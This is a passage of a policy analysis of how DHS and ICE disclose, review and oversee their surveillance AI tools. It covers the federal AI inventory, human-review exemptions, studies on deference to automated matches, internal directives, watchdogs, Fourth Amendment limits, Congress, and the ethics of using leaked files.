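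Some entries lacked information that they did need. FedScoop found that Mobile Fortify, which agents had been using since May 2025, still had no completed impact assessment, adequate fail-safe or appeal process. DHS has since updated the entry to say that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gives no results or error rate. ICE says it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, because CBP runs them. ICE therefore relies on CBP to know how often the matches its officers act on are wrong.

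DHS posted an update in July, more than three months after the deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the missing information for high-impact tools, but that some changes removed information. CBP reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards. This appears to conflict with M-25-21, which requires a public summary of each such decision and the reason for it, though CBP may have published one elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold it.

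ICE moved a license plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. The new label exempts the tool from the safeguards if the program is small and short. ICE didn't explain the change and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress".

One of the better entries covers Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool. DHS raised its classification to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process "not applicable", which is odd for a system that could affect whether someone gets on a plane.

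Levinson-Waldman, of the Brennan Center, and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes's summary of their analysis, the inventory also lacks the detail the public would need to judge the risks of particular systems. This lack of detail is the more serious problem, because DHS could answer every question on OMB's form without revealing how often a tool is wrong.

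### The dispute over human review

DHS justifies most of its exemptions by arguing that the AI only supports officers, who make the decisions. It applies this reasoning to Elite, the Palantir app that helps agents find people to deport. According to the inventory, Elite only produces addresses in a standard format, and those addresses are not a principal basis for any significant decision.

M-25-21 partly supports DHS. An AI tool can contribute to an important decision without being high-impact if its output is not "a principal basis" for that decision. But the memorandum also states that a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review doesn't settle whether a tool qualifies. That depends on how much the decision relies on the output, which can be "a principal basis" without being the only one.

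Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that people can't review an AI's output independently, because the output shapes what they think. Her best example is the border surveillance tower. DHS exempts the towers on the grounds that the AI only signals when it recognizes something, such as a person or vehicle. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents can check whether an alert shows a person or a cow, but not whether the tower missed someone.

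Froude's general argument goes too far. If any influence on a decision were enough to make a tool high-impact, the word "principal" would mean nothing and almost every tool would qualify. She also writes as though DHS exempted all its immigration enforcement AI, but DHS lists Mobile Fortify as high-impact.

A better test is what would have happened without the output. Agents would often not have gone to that part of the desert without an alert, and they might not have knocked on that door without an address from Elite. By this test, both tools look high-impact, whoever makes the final decision.

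Experiments support Froude's concern about deference. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems it didn't flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

In 2012, Dror and colleagues secretly changed the order of candidate lists that fingerprint examiners received from a database during normal casework. Even these professionals were more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, including when the true match was further down. An agent does a very similar task with a list of names from a face search, but with far less training and time.

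The department's own research office funded some of the evidence. In a 2020 experiment, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces matched. Some volunteers first saw a decision labeled as coming from a computer or another person. They could still distinguish matching from non-matching pairs equally well, but seeing the decision changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them a match. A reviewer who looks carefully can therefore still lean toward the machine's answer.

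None of these studies tested immigration agents, so they don't show how often agents defer to a wrong match. They suggest that human review catches some errors but misses others, so it is a reasonable safeguard but doesn't justify dropping other safeguards.

Review also works badly if the data already reflect earlier decisions. Until it retired the tool in 2026, ICE used Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants with pending cases were to abscond. Mackler explains that one input was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer monitoring could therefore raise the score, which could then justify even closer monitoring. An officer who saw only the score could not have known whether earlier monitoring had raised it.

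### The department's ban on large-scale monitoring

DHS also has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, which dates from January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported that month that the directive listed forbidden uses. A revised version took effect in September 2026, and the directive was still in force late that year.

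According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the revision kept one of the most important bans with minimal changes. DHS still may not use AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", or to make improper predictions about people's emotional state or future behavior.

What the ban covers depends largely on the word "improper". A system that followed every passenger through a terminal would be large-scale tracking, but DHS would presumably call it a proper part of airport security. The Thomson Reuters contract looks much more like something the ban covers, because it lets ICE monitor a million people and look for signs of future crime. After awarding the contract, ICE told Wilkinson that it "will assess" whether any AI in the service is consistent with the directive.

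The revision also lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, which includes the safeguards in M-25-21. But M-25-21 contains no general ban on mass monitoring, so the department's ban is easier to waive than a requirement to train operators. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objects that waivers need no independent review and never expire.

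He is right about the weakness, although there is no evidence so far that DHS has waived the monitoring ban. The ban still has some value while it stands, because officials who want an exception must at least document it.

Under the revised policy, DHS agencies must also share AI code and models with one another, as M-25-21 requires. This saves money, but a tool can pass to an agency with a very different purpose. Software that CBP or ICE took over from a passenger study would need a new privacy review, because a review of scanner research would not have covered arrests.

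Under a separate DHS directive, face recognition should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes most immigration arrests. DHS removed the directive from its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. Removing a directive from a website doesn't repeal it, but it makes it harder for people to read the rule and hold agents to it.

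### Auditors and internal watchdogs

The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, made 20 recommendations about AI in January 2025. According to Mackler, the audit found that DHS had not done enough to show that its AI systems complied with the rules, including by documenting how it tested them for effects on privacy and civil rights. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* adds that DHS needed to carry out its AI strategy, strengthen oversight and report more openly.

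In February 2026 the inspector general announced another audit, which covers how DHS collects, shares and protects biometric data and other personal information in immigration enforcement. This audit is closer to what critics of Mobile Fortify want to know than the earlier one, which dealt mainly with how DHS governs AI in general.

DHS's AI inventory has become more complete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined, and in 2024 GAO still found gaps in DHS's. The 2024 inventory was a big improvement, listing 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. By February 2026 GAO was satisfied that DHS had supplied the required information, EconoTimes reports, though that finding didn't cover whether the tools worked.

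DHS has meanwhile weakened the offices that could press it for more. In March 2025 it cut almost the entire staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) points out that DHS had relied on this office to check AI tools, although the office had no power to enforce its conclusions. Still, it could investigate complaints and ask awkward questions before a tool went into use.

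The revised AI directive narrows the privacy office's job. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now only has to ensure that it complies with them. The new wording gives the officer less support for objecting to a system that is legal but intrusive.

Large purchases have lost a layer of review too. GAO (2026) reported that DHS decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that oversaw its major acquisitions, and that three months later officials were unsure how much oversight would remain. A $175,000 feasibility study would have been too small for that office to review, but it might have reviewed a national rollout of the finished product.

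### What the Constitution limits

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and DHS can't waive it. But it offers only weak protection against much of what the leaked projects would do.

**Public cameras.** Courts have generally held that watching people in public is not a search. In 1973 the Supreme Court reasoned that people cannot expect their faces to be secret from the world. Courts also let airport screeners search passengers without suspicion, as long as the search is limited to what security requires. Video analysis at a checkpoint would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. DHS would have a weaker case if it kept records of everyone's movements for years and used them for unrelated investigations.

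**Fingerprints.** In 1985 the Court ruled that police could not take a suspect to the station for fingerprinting without a warrant, consent or probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe the person had committed a crime. It suggested that a quick scan on the spot might need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, if there was reason to think the prints would help show whether the person was involved. Portable scanners make these scans practical. Face recognition is the least reliable biometric but has the least constitutional protection, because an agent can photograph a face from across the street without stopping anyone.

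**Long-term tracking.** In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, because those records reveal so much about the person's life. It said the ruling did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras. One trip through an airport reveals much less than a week of phone records, but a network that linked someone's appearances at airports, stations and stadiums for months would be much closer to the tracking in *Carpenter*.

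**Purchased data.** *Carpenter* concerned records that the government forced a phone company to hand over. Agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. Gibbons-Shapiro considers such purchases a Fourth Amendment violation and recommends that states follow Montana, which has barred its government from buying phone data this way. In 2024, the House passed a bill to restrict federal purchases, but it didn't become law.

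The Fourth Amendment would do little to restrict the 911 project, because callers give their information to the authorities voluntarily. But they give it to get help, which is a good reason for Congress or the states to limit its use even if the Constitution doesn't.

### Congress

The bills to restrict Mobile Fortify and other face recognition came in January and February 2026, so they can't have been a response to the leak. The broadest request for information also came before the leak. On February 27, two days before the files appeared online, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked then-Secretary Kristi Noem for a description of every DHS surveillance program, with its costs and privacy assessments, by March 13.

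Their letter also addressed reports that TSA had begun checking domestic passengers' details for ICE, to find people with deportation orders. The members asked what legal authority TSA had for this and how it had met the privacy requirements that Congress set for passenger vetting. If passenger lists collected for security screening can be used for immigration enforcement, camera records from the airport project could be too.

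Members of the minority party can ask such questions but can't issue subpoenas on their own. In October 2025, Representative Shontel Brown wrote to DHS about its "digital dragnet." Gibbons-Shapiro reports that DHS replied in April 2026 and acknowledged using a "specific tool," but provided none of the documents on safeguards that Brown had requested.

The unofficial House hearing in July came after the leak, but the testimony described earlier was about Palantir, no-bid contracts and systems already in use. Congress is unlikely to prioritize small research awards while ICE is scanning faces on the street.

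### What the leak added, and the objection to using it

Most oversight of DHS surveillance in this period came from other sources. Lawsuits under the public-records law revealed that ICE's internal list of AI tools differed from its public one. An internal privacy document showed that people can't refuse a Mobile Fortify scan. These records concern systems that agents were using and include facts that DHS had not published.

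The March leak drew attention to projects before DHS had a finished product, when they are easiest to change. For example, a company can add a limit on data storage to a design more easily than to a system at 400 airports.

A reporter could have found many of the same projects legally by searching the award database for the 2025 topic codes, so the leak mostly gave reporters a reason to search.

Critics of using stolen data have good arguments. Hackers can alter a file or leave things out, and readers may not be able to tell. Publishing the file also exposes applicants who have done nothing wrong, and attention to such releases may encourage more, including ones as dangerous as the October leak.

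The usual defense is that the public interest in the information can outweigh how someone obtained it. American law gives this view considerable support. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

That defense is much stronger for publishing the awards, which concern public money, than for publishing the applicants' personal details. Distributed Denial of Secrets could have published only the awards file, or removed the personal details from the other file, and left out almost nothing useful for oversight.
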